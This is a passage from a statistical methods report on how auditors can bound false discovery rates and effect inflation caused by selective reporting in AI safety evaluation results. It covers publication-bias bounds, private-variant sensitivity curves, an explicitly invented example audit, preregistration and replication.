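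Hong and colleagues say that the trial was too small. They had planned for 90% power, assuming success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. Few people in either group succeeded, which lowered the power. They calculated afterward that it was about 36% for detecting a doubling of the odds of success and 73% for detecting a tripling. If half of such trials tested an AI that doubled the odds and half tested one with no effect, 40% of the null results would be falsely reassuring. For a tripling, the rate would be 22%.

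The same data could also have supported an alarming headline. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group (one-sided p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (one-sided p = 0.025). A team could have led with that last comparison if it wanted a significant result, or with the main outcome if it wanted a null one. Hong and colleagues registered the trial before the participants started, and registered their statistical analysis plan before they learned who was in which group, so neither preference could easily have determined which result they led with.

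A second study from 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a large effect on computer-based work. Access to language models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%, an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This doesn't contradict the laboratory trial, because answering a question about virology is different from keeping cells alive. But a developer who cites only the laboratory trial and a critic who cites only the computer-based study will leave readers with opposite impressions, even though both studies are sound.

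Developers also choose which models to test in uplift trials. The Future of Life Institute found no uplift trial for any of the nine models it graded. Anthropic had run trials on the previous version of its model, and the institute found no mention of a randomized trial from OpenAI since the release of GPT-5. Cost and delay could innocently explain these gaps. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after their trial ended, by which time developers had released newer models. An auditor who finds a null result for an older model should not assume it holds for its successor.

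*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims. This would reduce false alarms, but applying the same threshold to claims of no effect would be a mistake. In a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, it would cut the power to detect a doubling from 36% to roughly 10% and raise the false reassurance rate from 40% to about 48%. The guidelines' emphasis on effect sizes with confidence intervals is more useful here, because the upper end of the interval shows how large an increase in danger the trial failed to exclude.

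### Ranges to try

The auditor should fix a range for each kind of result before estimating anything, because the low end of the range largely determines the upper bound on the FDR. The ranges below are judgments based on little evidence, and an auditor who obtains a developer's records should replace them.

| Kind of result | Likely selection rule | Range of ρ to try | How weak the evidence is |
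|---|---|---|---|
| New model is safer than another | Best of several private variants | 0.5 to 1 | Variant counts come from one leaderboard of human preferences, not from safety tests |
| Difference graded by a single judge model | Smallest p-value over many settings, or stopping at the first success | 0.25 to 1.2 | Rough conversion from social science labeling |
| New attack works | Large effects preferred, with free choice of judge and attempt budget | 0.25 to 1 | No measurements; low end borrowed from labeling |
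| Result from an automated research system | Best test score among the candidates | 0.5 to 1 | Two systems from 2025 on one invented task |
| Favorable comparison in a system card | Good news published or placed first | 0.4 to 1 | Studies count missing details, not withheld results; range borrowed from medicine |
| "No significant increase in danger" | Significant results withheld, or tests repeated until one finds nothing | Not applicable; vary power from 30% to 95% and attempts from 1 to 10 | Power known for one trial; number of attempts unknown |

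## Bounding how much selective reporting inflates measured effects

An auditor who knew the FDR exactly still would not know how large the true effects are. Suppose a training method lowers harmful compliance by exactly 3 percentage points wherever evaluators try it, and each comparison has a standard error of 2.5 points. A gap must reach 4.9 points to be significant, and about 22% of the comparisons are significant. If evaluators publish only those, the published gaps average 6.3 points, about twice the true effect, even though none of them is a false discovery.

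Faridani showed that published test statistics alone can't put an upper limit on how much selective reporting inflates measured effects. The auditor therefore has to make an assumption about the missing results. It can be about what share of results evaluators published, how strongly they preferred to publish favorable results, or how many model variants a developer tried in private.

### A maximum set by the share of results published

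Copas and Jackson (2004), in *A bound for publication bias based on the fraction of unpublished studies*, worked out the largest inflation that selection can cause when the share published is known. For comparisons of equal precision it is

Maximum inflation = σ × φ(Φ⁻¹(s)) / s

Here σ is the standard error of each comparison, and s is the share of all results that evaluators published. (The original formula calls this share p, which would clash with the p-value.) Φ⁻¹(s) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share s of the area to its left, and φ is the height of the curve at that point.

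Each result is the true effect plus a chance error, so the inflation is the average chance error among the published results. It is largest when evaluators publish the results with the largest errors. The top share s of a normal distribution averages φ(Φ⁻¹(s))/s standard deviations above the mean, so no selection rule can inflate the average by more than this. In the opening example, 22% of results are published and the formula gives 3.3 points, which is the whole gap between 6.3 and 3. Publishing only significant results in the hoped-for direction is therefore the worst case when all comparisons are equally precise.

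We can consider an example with ten published comparisons, each with a standard error of 2.5 points, whose pooled difference is 6 points. We assume for now that the true effect is the same in all of them.

| Share published | Maximum inflation | Smallest true effect | Lower 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Half | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| One in 10 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| One in 27 | 5.5 | 0.5 | −0.8 |

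The last column also allows for sampling error, using the formulas in *Confidence Intervals and P-values for Meta Analysis with Publication Bias* (Henmi, Copas and Eguchi, 2006). When half the results are missing, the column gives 2.9 points. Subtracting both the maximum inflation and the usual margin of error would give 2.5, which is too pessimistic because the two worst cases can't occur together. The rule that inflates the average most publishes only the highest results, which also makes the published results less scattered. By these formulas, the claim that the method works holds unless evaluators published fewer than about one result in 14. That threshold is rough because the formulas rely on large-sample approximations and there are only ten comparisons.

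The difference matters in real data. Fourteen trials of giving mothers corticosteroids before a premature birth suggested that the drugs cut infant deaths by almost 40%. Copas and Jackson informally judged that nine unpublished trials could upset this conclusion, while Henmi and colleagues put the number at 13. Henmi and colleagues also reanalyzed 37 studies of passive smoking and lung cancer, and found that 19 missing studies would be enough to remove the statistical significance. An earlier analysis, which assumed a particular selection formula, had put that number at 28. Nobody can check such a formula against the published studies, so the higher number gives little extra reassurance.

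Pooling more comparisons doesn't reduce the maximum inflation. With 1,000 published comparisons instead of ten, the margin of error around the pooled difference would shrink from 1.5 points to about 0.15, but the bound with half of all comparisons published would still be 2.0 points. A large collection can therefore give a precise but inflated estimate. Using more independent prompts in each comparison does lower the bound, because it lowers σ. Four times as many would halve it.

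That remedy has a limit if the true effects vary across settings. The chance errors then include the luck of testing a setting where the method works unusually well, so σ becomes √(SE² + τ²), where τ is the standard deviation of the true effects. If τ is 2.5 points, the bound when half the results are published rises from 2.0 to 2.8 points, and adding prompts cannot bring it below 2.0.

The formula bounds the average inflation over many collections, so the inflation in one small collection can exceed it by chance. Williamson and Gamble (2007), in *Application and investigation of a bound for outcome reporting bias*, simulated this for medical trials. In one setting, five small trials tested a treatment with no effect, and two of them did not report the result. The typical true bias was 0.35 on the log odds scale. The bound usually overcorrected slightly, but in the worst 2.5% of runs it fell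 short of the true bias by 0.23 or more. The shortfalls were much smaller with 300 patients per group than with 25.

### When publication depends on the test statistic

When comparisons differ in precision, Copas and Jackson replace σ with Σ(1/σᵢ) / Σ(1/σᵢ²), which gives precise comparisons the most influence. If half the comparisons have a standard error of 1.5 points and half have 3.5, the formula gives 1.8 points. This version assumes that, on average, more precise comparisons are at least as likely to be published as less precise ones. The assumption holds automatically when all comparisons are equally precise.

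*Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that the assumption can fail when publication depends on the test statistic, because less precise tests can then be more likely to be published. Suppose a remedy helps in some settings and backfires in others, and evaluators hide only clearly bad results. In a setting where the remedy backfires, a precise test gives a strongly negative statistic and stays hidden, while an imprecise test gives a statistic near zero and gets published.

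Hu and colleagues derive a wider bound that covers every rule under which the chance of publication rises with the test statistic, or with its absolute size. The bound has no simple formula, so a computer searches for the rule that causes the most bias. The search extends a numerical method from Zhou, Huang and Hattori (2023), *Nonparametric worst-case bounds for publication bias on the summary receiver operating characteristic*. That earlier method closely reproduced the original bound on the corticosteroid trials. The table shows one set of simulations, with 25 studies before selection, widely varying true effects and publication that depended on the test statistic.

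| Share published | Bias exceeded the Copas–Jackson bound | Bias exceeded the wider bound | Typical width of the wider bound, relative to Copas–Jackson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% of runs | 10% | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 94% | 2% | 2.6 times |
| 10% | 88% | 49% | 1.8 times |

The assumption about precision is probably not the only cause of the simpler bound's high failure rates. Hu and colleagues estimated τ from the published studies alone. Selection removes one side of the distribution, so the published studies vary less than the full set. The estimate of τ is therefore too small, and so is any bound calculated from it. In further simulations with less variation in the true effects, the Copas–Jackson bound did much better, though the bias still exceeded it in more than 10% of runs in almost every case. An auditor using either bound should therefore try several values of τ, including some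 well above the estimate. Neither bound is dependable with so few studies if only a tenth of the results were published.

### Giving more weight to unfavorable results

The share published is hard to guess because it depends on how many tests evaluators ran and forgot. *Sensitivity Analysis for Publication Bias in Meta-Analyses* (Mathur and VanderWeele, 2019) instead varies how many times as likely a study is to be published if it is "affirmative", meaning significant and in the desired direction. This ratio compares affirmative results with all others, whereas the selection ratio ρ compares two groups of significant results.

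If affirmative results were five times as likely to be published, each published non-affirmative result would represent five times as many tests as an affirmative one, so the auditor gives it five times the weight. Suppose seven of the ten comparisons in the example are significant, with an average of 7.5 points, and the other three average 2.5. The plain average is 6.0 points. The weighted average is (7 × 7.5 + 5 × 3 × 2.5) / (7 + 5 × 3), or 4.1 points. With a ratio of 20, it is 3.0. The weighted average never falls below 2.5, the average of the three non-affirmative results, however large the ratio.

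*Assessing robustness to worst case publication bias using a simple subset meta-analysis* (Mathur, 2024) recommends reporting that last figure, since it takes only an ordinary meta-analysis of the non-affirmative results. If it remains clearly in the hoped-for direction, no amount of favoritism toward affirmative results can fully account for the finding. If it doesn't, the auditor can look for the tipping point, meaning how strong the favoritism would have to be to eliminate the average effect. Mathur and VanderWeele's web tool gives an example of how to report this, in which significant results would need to be at least 30 times as likely to be published for the average effect to vanish.

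The worst case is severe by design. If the true effect in the example were 6 points and evaluators published everything, the non-significant results would average about 3.3 points, because chance pulled those estimates down. But Mathur reports that the worst-case estimate kept the same direction as the ordinary one in 66% of a sample of meta-analyses across the sciences, and that its confidence interval also excluded zero in 25% of the sample. Among 99 trials that compared atraumatic (blunt-tipped) needles with conventional ones for spinal taps, the risk ratio for headaches moved from 0.50 to 0.71, which still indicates a benefit. For a class of cancer drugs, the ratio moved from 0.82 to 1.03, which does not. Across 13 psychology meta-analyses, *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* reports that the average effect fell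 from 0.39 standard deviations to 0.17.

This method also copes with p-hacking better than most alternatives, because it discards the significant results that p-hackers produce. It assumes that publication doesn't favor the larger effects among the non-affirmative results. It requires some non-affirmative results, and with only three, as here, the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 5.3 points. The FDR estimators ignore non-significant results, so an auditor who collects data only for them can't run this check.

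### How many private variants a margin can survive

The methods so far pool many results, but an auditor often has only a single claim, such as "our new model is safer than its rival," and suspects that the developer privately scored several versions and announced the best one. Yang and Chen ask how many such versions a published margin can withstand.

Their model treats each variant's score as its true ability plus several kinds of luck. Some luck comes from the difficulty of the test items and affects every model equally, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Some belongs to the developer's whole family of variants, which tend to fail on the same items. The rest is specific to one variant, and this is the part that picking a winner exploits. The sibling correlation, written r here, measures how closely the variants' scores move together. Let b be the correlation between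 a variant's score and the rival's. The margins over the rival then have a correlation with one another of

c = 1 − (1 − r) / (2 × (1 − b))

Even if all the models' scores were independent, c would be 0.5, because every margin subtracts the same rival's score.

The null hypothesis is that none of the variants truly beats the rival. A false alarm is most likely if all of them are exactly as good as the rival, so the calculation assumes that. Let z be the published margin divided by its standard error. The probability that the best of k variants would reach z by luck is

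Probability = 1 − E[ Φ( (z − √c × H) / √(1 − c) )^k ]

H is the luck that all the margins share, and E averages over its standard normal distribution. For a given H, Φ(…) is the chance that one variant's margin stays below z, and its kth power is the chance that all k margins do. For each sibling correlation r, the auditor finds the largest k that keeps the chance of at least one margin reaching z at or below 5%. Plotting that k against r gives a sensitivity curve. The curve doesn't estimate how many variants the developer tried.

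With b at 0.5, a one-sided test and the 27 variants that Meta is known to have tested on Chatbot Arena, the thresholds are as follows:

| Sibling correlation | Threshold for z with 27 variants | Number of independent tries with the same threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 19 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 5 |

Without correction, the one-sided 5% threshold is z = 1.645. For 27 tries, the Bonferroni correction raises it to 2.90 by dividing the 5% by the number of tries, which requires no assumption about how the variants are correlated. If the variants always scored the same, 27 tries would be equivalent to one and the threshold would remain 1.645.

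The bound has to use the lowest correlation between any two variants, because an average can hide an unusual variant that offers another chance of selecting a high score.

In the same model, the best of 27 equally good variants with uncorrelated margins comes out about 2.0 standard errors too high on average, just under the Copas–Jackson maximum of 2.2 for one result published in 27. If the margins have a correlation of 0.56, the inflation falls to 1.3 standard errors. An auditor with evidence that the variants are alike can therefore set a much tighter limit than the published share alone would allow.

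In the earlier refusal example, a retrained model refused 88% of 200 harmful requests and the ordinary model refused 80%, a gap of 2.88 paired standard errors. The comparator here is the model from which the developer made the variants. If the variants are as closely correlated with it as with one another, c is 0.5 whatever that correlation is. The gap then remains significant for up to roughly 50 private tries, while the Bonferroni correction would allow only 25. But if the 200 prompts are 50 requests each phrased in four ways, with a correlation of 0.3 between phrasings of the same request, the gap shrinks to 2.1 standard errors and remains significant for only three tries. The way the evaluators wrote the prompts therefore matters more here than any plausible error in the correlation among variants.

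### The audit of a capability leaderboard

Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked openly available models by their average score on six capability benchmarks. They examined 394 claims that one developer's model was better than the next-ranked model from another developer. The median gap was 0.17 standard errors, and only three claims passed even the uncorrected test, so nearly all of them failed regardless of how many hidden variants there were.

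Leaderboards may still contain many real differences, because neighbors in a dense ranking are the hardest pairs to separate. The first model may well be better than the fiftieth. Safety claims in a system card are more likely to concern large gaps that the developer chose to highlight, so more of them should pass the uncorrected test. Because the developer chose those gaps, selection also deserves more attention in system cards than on leaderboards.

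The leaderboard's top claim had a gap of 2.61 standard errors. With 27 private variants, the claim holds only if the sibling correlation is at least 0.689. That calculation treats the standard error and the correlation with the rival as known, but both are estimated from the winner's own answers, so picking a winner can distort them too. When Yang and Chen allowed for this, the required correlation rose to 0.849. At a sibling correlation of 0.56, the claim holds for up to 17 variants under the simpler calculation and up to eight under the stricter one.

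To check whether 0.849 is realistic, they measured 12 families of related public models and found that the lowest correlation within each family ranged from 0.565 to 0.792. In six families they trained themselves, the lowest correlation was at most 0.72. The top claim would fail at all of these values. However, these measurements don't prove anything about a private family, and nobody knows whether the winning developer tested 27 variants, or any at all. The third-ranked claim lost its support with only three variants, while one claim on a newer version of the leaderboard, with a gap of 3.01 standard errors, survived every adjustment shown for 27.

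The sibling correlation also depends heavily on how the auditor measures it. In one family of five models, the correlation across all individual questions was about 0.9, but the correlation of the average scores was only 0.46. The average gave equal weight to MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions, and GSM8K, a mathematics test with 1,319. GSM8K, being smaller, is noisier and accounted for 91% of the chance variation in the average, and the five models often disagreed on it. When Yang and Chen treated MMLU's 57 subjects, instead of its individual questions, as the random sample, the correlation of the average scores rose to 0.92.

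A safety score that averages a large set of refusal prompts with a few dozen agent tasks would have the same problem. The auditor would have to calculate the correlation for that average, with the same assumption about which prompts or topics could have been different. High agreement on individual prompts does not by itself show that private variants caused little inflation.

### Changes needed for safety scores

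None of these methods was designed for safety evaluations, so each needs some adaptation. The Copas–Jackson bound requires results on a common scale, so a 6-point drop in harmful compliance on one benchmark can't be pooled with a 6-point drop on another that has easier prompts. Log odds ratios are more comparable, but when nearly all the answers are refusals, the estimate and its standard error are correlated and the normal approximation becomes inaccurate. Henmi and colleagues give the same warning about medical trials with few deaths.

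The assumption about precision is also less natural than in medicine, where a large clinical trial is expensive and hard to hide. In AI safety, a developer can run 100,000 automated prompts overnight and tell nobody, while a small trial with human participants takes months and involves outside partners who expect a publication. If larger tests are more likely to go unpublished, the auditor needs the wider bound from Hu and colleagues, or can group results by precision and apply the simple formula within each group.

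The standard errors have to include every source of chance variation. In some of Messing's examples, ignoring disagreement between judge models makes the standard error 53% too small. With an error of that size, a reported standard error of 2.5 points should be 5.3, and the maximum inflation with half the results published would be 4.2 points rather than 2.0. Selection modeling does not account for the bias caused by a judge that consistently favors one model's style.

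Sometimes the auditor can count the missing results. Williamson and Gamble used the bound on medical trials where researchers had probably measured an outcome but didn't report it. In a cancer example, five trials reported the outcome and four didn't, and the adjustment reduced the estimated benefit from 0.36 to 0.045 on the log odds scale. The equivalent for AI would be a standard test that nine developers ran and only five reported. With a standard error of 2.5 points, the inflation is at most 1.8 points if each developer ran the test once. Repeated runs would lower the share published and raise the bound.

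The Copas–Jackson bound applies to bias in either direction, so it is useful for reassuring results. Suppose ten published tests find that a model raises some danger by an average of 1 point. If developers withheld as many results as they published, the true increase could be as high as 3 points before allowing for sampling error. Mathur's method is harder to apply to reassuring results because it covers selection for significant results in the desired direction, not selection for null results.

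The sensitivity curve requires the developer to fix the set of variants before seeing any test scores. Developers may select among those variants however they like, including by a different private score. But if they look at which prompts a model failed, train it further and test it again on the same prompts, the guarantee no longer applies. This is a serious restriction, since most safety training works by finding failures and fixing them.

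Sibling correlations measured on capability tests may not carry over to safety tests either. In Yang and Chen's families, variants trained by preference optimization (training on pairs of better and worse answers) had a median score correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.42 to 0.58 for the fine-tuned families. Developers often use preference training for safety, so safety variants probably are very similar on mathematics questions. But safety training is meant to change refusals, and two variants with the same mathematics score could respond quite differently to harmful requests. Until someone measures the correlation on safety prompts, the auditor should report the whole curve along with the Bonferroni limit.

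A passing margin is also evidence only that at least one of the developer's variants beats the comparator, and that variant may not be the one released. If the standard error is correct, the same threshold still keeps the overall chance of approving a released model that is no better than its comparator at 5% or less.

### When fresh test data is better

Bounds are for when the auditor can't repeat the measurement. If the model is still available and new prompts are easy to get, the auditor can remove the selection problem, rather than estimate its size, by testing the released version again on new prompts. In the 200-prompt comparison, if the auditor used 200 new requests of the same kind, the gap between the two models would have a standard error of about 2.8 points and no inflation from earlier choices. The ordinary threshold of 1.645 would apply, no matter how many variants the developer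 had tried or how closely it had studied the old prompts. The auditor should leave out the old score, because averaging it with the new one would bring back part of the inflation.

Fresh data is the only sound remedy when a developer has used the test to improve the model. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in systems that search automatically for better prompts, where the winner's score on the search examples tends to be too high. After the search ends, the paper's method, SIREN, freezes a shortlist of candidates and takes a pool of test items that the search never used. It repeatedly splits this pool in two, using one part to decide each candidate's weight and the other to measure performance. The reported score is the average over the splits, and resampling the items gives its confidence interval. In experiments with 11 openly available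 models, using SIREN sometimes changed the conclusion about whether the tuned prompt beat the default one.

The theory behind SIREN requires weights that change smoothly with the candidates' scores, so the winner doesn't get all the weight. With the setting used in the main experiments, two candidates that score 80% and 70% get weights of about 52% and 48%. SIREN's score is then close to an average over the shortlist, which is useful for judging a tuning procedure but not one released model. An auditor checking a safety claim about a particular model can more simply test that model alone on the new items.

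When evaluators retest on fresh data, the new prompts have to come from the same population as the old ones, or a lower score may only mean that the new prompts were harder. Evaluators also have to report every retest. Some tests are impractical to repeat, because a laboratory trial with 153 novices takes months, expert-written questions about dangerous biology are scarce, and a developer may have withdrawn the model. In these cases the auditor has to rely on the bounds. The Copas–Jackson formula is usually the easiest to apply because it needs only the standard errors, the spread of true effects and an assumed share published.

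## Running the audit and reporting it

The audit in this section and its 200 results are invented. They illustrate the calculation from the first count to the final report, but they are not evidence about real safety research.

### An invented audit of 200 results

An auditor wants to know whether fewer than half of the significant findings about safety training are false. The population is every claim published in 2025 that a training method makes a language model comply less often with harmful requests. The auditor finds 500 such claims in 120 papers and, after discarding faulty extractions, has usable p-values for 260 of them (52%). Of these, 200 are significant, four from each of 50 papers. The auditor keeps more than one result per paper because keeping only one would leave too little data.

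Before looking at any p-values, the auditor sets the cut-off λ at 0.025 and writes down the claim to test. Most of the comparisons depend on a single judge model, so the selection ratio ρ could plausibly be as low as 0.25. The auditor decides to try values of ρ from 0.25 to 1, since values above 1 would only lower the bound.

Thirty of the 200 p-values turn out to lie between 0.025 and 0.05. Doubling 30 and dividing by 200 gives an estimated FDR of 30%. The standard error is 2 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200), or 5 percentage points. Dividing the estimate by 2ρ/(1 + ρ) then gives an upper bound for each selection ratio:

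| ρ | Upper bound | With sampling error | With sampling error and clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 38% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 57% | 63% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 96% | 100% |
| Lowest ρ at which "fewer than half are false" holds | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.72 |

The last row gives the tipping point, the weakest departure from the assumed selection rule that would overturn the claim. In the second column, the bound reaches 50% when 2ρ/(1 + ρ) equals 0.30/0.50, or 0.6, so ρ is 0.43.

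The estimate of 30% could be too low by chance. Its one-sided 95% upper limit is 30 + 1.645 × 5.05, or 38.3%. Using that figure instead raises the tipping point to 0.62. Hung and Fithian's counting method, adapted to the step rule, gives the same threshold.

That limit treats the 200 results as independent, but four results from one paper usually share a model, a judge and a set of prompts. If whether a result lies above 0.025 has a correlation of one third between any two results from the same paper, the variance doubles (1 + 3 × 1/3 = 2). The standard error then rises to 7 points and the tipping point to 0.72.

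The auditor considered any ρ from 0.25 to 1 plausible, and the claim fails over more than half of that range. So the audit doesn't establish that fewer than half of the findings are false.

### Varying power and the cut-off

The upper bound assumes a power of 100%. At lower power some of the 30 results above the cut-off are true, and solving for the FDR that fits the count, with the curve t^γ for real effects, gives these values before sampling error:

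| ρ | Power 50% | Power 80% | Power 100% (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 22% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 40% | 45% |
| 0.25 | 68% | 73% | 75% |
| Tipping point | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.43 |

Assuming a power of 50% instead of 100% lowers the tipping point only from 0.43 to 0.33. An auditor with time to investigate one more quantity should therefore choose ρ.

The auditor also repeats the calculation at higher cut-offs, treating the results as independent:

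| λ | Results above λ | Estimate | Standard error | Tipping point | Tipping point with sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 30 | 30% | 5 points | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| 0.035 | 16 | 27% | 6 points | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| 0.045 | 5 | 25% | 11 points | 0.33 | 0.76 |

An auditor who chose λ after seeing this table could make the claim look stronger by picking 0.035 or weaker by picking 0.045. Fixing λ in advance and reporting every row prevents this.

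Cao and colleagues also suggest fixing it at the median of the published p-values or at another quantile chosen beforehand. The median is a bad choice for this claim because half the results lie above it and the estimator multiplies that half by a number greater than one, so the estimate can never fall below 50%.

### What the report should contain

Cao and colleagues expect policy makers to prefer several FDR estimates, each with a summary of its selection rule, to a single estimate under the p-below-0.05 rule. That seems right, but readers given a grid of estimates without a conclusion may pick the estimate they like. The report should open with the population audited and the share of its results that were usable, then give the full grid over ρ, power and λ, the tipping point, and a plain-language conclusion. Bounds on effect size should go in a separate table, because a true finding can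 still be greatly exaggerated.

For the invented audit, the summary could read:

This audit covers claims, published in 2025, that a training method makes language models comply less often with harmful requests. Of 500 claims, 260 gave a usable p-value, and 200 of those were significant. If evaluators published all significant results equally readily, at most 42% of the 200 are false. If they published results with p-values between 0.025 and 0.05 half as readily as stronger ones, at most 63% are false. We cannot tell from the published results which assumption is closer to the truth, so the audit does not establish that fewer than half of the findings are false. It would if we knew that evaluators published the weaker results more than 72% as readily as the stronger ones.

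Readers will still misunderstand some of this, so the report should correct the likeliest mistakes directly:

- An FDR of 40% doesn't mean that a particular finding has a 40% chance of being false. With a ρ of 0.5 and a power of 80%, the fitted model gives a 24% chance for a finding with a p-value of 0.001 and a 91% chance for one with a p-value of 0.04. A finding's design and any later replications matter too.
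- The upper bound of 75% is a limit under one assumption. It is not an estimate that three quarters of the findings are false.
- Failing to show that fewer than half are false doesn't show that more than half are.
- The range for ρ is not a probability distribution, and its midpoint is no more likely than its ends.
- The FDR describes the 200 significant findings. It doesn't cover the 240 claims without a usable p-value, and it is the wrong measure for claims that a model poses no added danger.

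The report should state the unusable 48% in its own sentence. If papers that omit the necessary data also have weaker results, the FDR for all 500 claims is higher than the estimates in the grid.

### Counts and logs of the tests behind the results

The auditor would learn most from a count of every test that the evaluators ran. If they ran n tests and published 200 findings, Sorić's formula limits the FDR to (n/200 − 1) × 0.05/0.95. The published false findings can't outnumber all the false positives that occurred, so this limit holds whatever ρ is. The auditor could safely report that fewer than half of the findings are false if the count were below 2,100, or below about 1,800 after allowing for sampling error in independent tests. The count has to include reruns with a different judge or prompt, which evaluators may not think of as separate tests.

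With complete logs, the auditor can estimate ρ directly. Suppose a developer's logs contain 40 results with p-values below 0.025, of which it published 36, and 10 between 0.025 and 0.05, of which it published 6. The publication rates are 90% and 60%, so ρ is 0.67. But with so few results, the 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.1. Logs eight times as large, with the same rates, would narrow it to between 0.56 and 0.80. That interval still includes the tipping point of 0.72, so the auditor might need to pool logs from several developers. However, the developers who agree to share their logs may be the ones with the least to hide.

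### Registered plans

Researchers who preregister a study write down its hypothesis and planned analysis before they collect data. In a Registered Report, a journal also commits to publishing the study whatever the results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison by Scheel and colleagues in which 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers reported a positive result but only 44% of 71 Registered Reports did.

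If both groups tested equally promising ideas, a negative result was only about 3% as likely to appear in an ordinary paper as a positive one. But the ideas may have differed, since authors might prefer the format that guarantees publication when they doubt an idea. An auditor can also learn little about ρ from this comparison, because missing negative results would explain the whole gap and don't bias the simple estimator. The comparison is better evidence of how much a guarantee of publication can change what readers see.

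Cao and colleagues suggest that it may be reasonable to treat selection as unrelated to p, which makes ρ equal to 1, when authors or journals decide on publication before the p-value exists. An auditor can apply this to part of a collection. Suppose 60 of the 200 invented findings come from such studies, and 8 of those 60 have p-values above 0.025. Then at most 16 of the 60 are false. Of the other 140, 22 are above the cut-off, so up to 66 are false if ρ is 0.5. The total is at most 82, or 41%, compared with 45% before the split. The tipping point for ρ, before accounting for sampling error, falls from 0.43 to 0.35.

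Ordinary preregistration doesn't justify setting ρ to 1, because authors can still decide not to publish the finished study. Preregistration is also easier to evade in AI research than in psychology, since anyone can run an existing model many times before registering a plan.

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) simulated tests of anchoring, the tendency for a number mentioned earlier to pull a later estimate toward it, under 2,430 combinations of choices such as model, system prompt and treatment of outliers. Language models appeared to show strong anchoring, none, or the reverse, depending on the combination. In a template for preregistration, Vaccaro therefore asks researchers to state the exact model versions, the full text of prompts, the judge model and its instructions, the rules for handling refused or malformed answers, and how many prompts and models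 they tried beforehand.

That last answer can go directly into the calculation. If a researcher tried 15 prompts and reported the smallest of 15 independent p-values, ρ is 0.70. If the researcher chose one prompt and then tested it once on new data, the earlier attempts no longer matter. The plan should also name the comparator, because no value of ρ corrects for a weak baseline. Lee cites a review of 82 articles on machine learning for fluid equations, in which 93% claimed to beat standard numerical methods but 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines.

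### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a safeguard against secret trial runs. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, then registers it along with precise criteria for which future models qualify. The confirmatory test uses the first qualifying model released afterward, so nobody outside that model's developer can have tuned the procedure to it.

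The team tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and the team assumed that none were. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, which should be the later day about half the time. The team ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models from four providers. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries.

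They then followed their own protocol, registering the experiment in March 2026. The first qualifying model to appear was Grok 4.20. Seven combinations had produced a false effect on the previous model, but only one did on Grok. In other checks, the protocol still blocked at least 60% of false effects when the researcher strategically chose which combination to register, and at least half when all the models came from one provider.

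The test defined a false effect loosely, as a shift of three percentage points, so 53% was enough in the diary task. A one-sided significance test would have required 59%. Roughly a quarter of the false effects also survived, so an auditor can move ρ toward 1 for studies registered this way but shouldn't assume it equals 1.

Safety evaluators could use the protocol for claims about a training method or a judge model. They can't use it to confirm that one existing model is safer than another, because testing a new model would change the claim. Because a developer can test its own next model long before release, the plan should name models from other companies, or an outside party should run the confirmatory test.

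### Rerunning a random sample

An auditor can avoid estimating ρ by repeating a random sample of the published comparisons on fresh prompts. Suppose the auditor reruns 80 of the 200 invented findings and 12 point in the opposite direction from the original. Doubling that count, as Hung and Fithian did for the psychology repeats, gives an estimated FDR of 30%, with a one-sided 95% limit of about 46%. That would support the claim that fewer than half of the 200 are false, provided the sample was random.

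Outside checks of this kind seem to be rare in safety research. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited outside confirmation of its main claim from a replication, audit or red-team exercise. One person coded the papers, and with only ten of them, the true share of papers that cite such confirmation could be as high as 28%.

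AI agents could make reruns much cheaper. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) found that agents can recover many published social science results from a paper's text and data, without the original code. But this is reproduction, which repeats the same analysis on the same data, so a false positive caused by an unlucky set of prompts will reproduce perfectly. The auditor needs replication with new data, which is closer to what *ReplicatorBench* (2026) tests. In its 39 cases from the social and behavioral sciences, the agent has to find the new data itself.

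Agents also fail often, even at reproduction. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, gave four agents 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference. For each paper, the team fixed one result to reproduce, how close the agent had to get, and a computing budget. The best agent in each group did as follows:

| What the original authors released | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
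|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 27% |
| Data, but no code | 15% |

For comparison, the paper cites a human researcher who had earlier reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the authors' code. The four agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Muse Spark 1.2. None of these is among the strongest models now available, so an auditor with better ones would probably get higher percentages.

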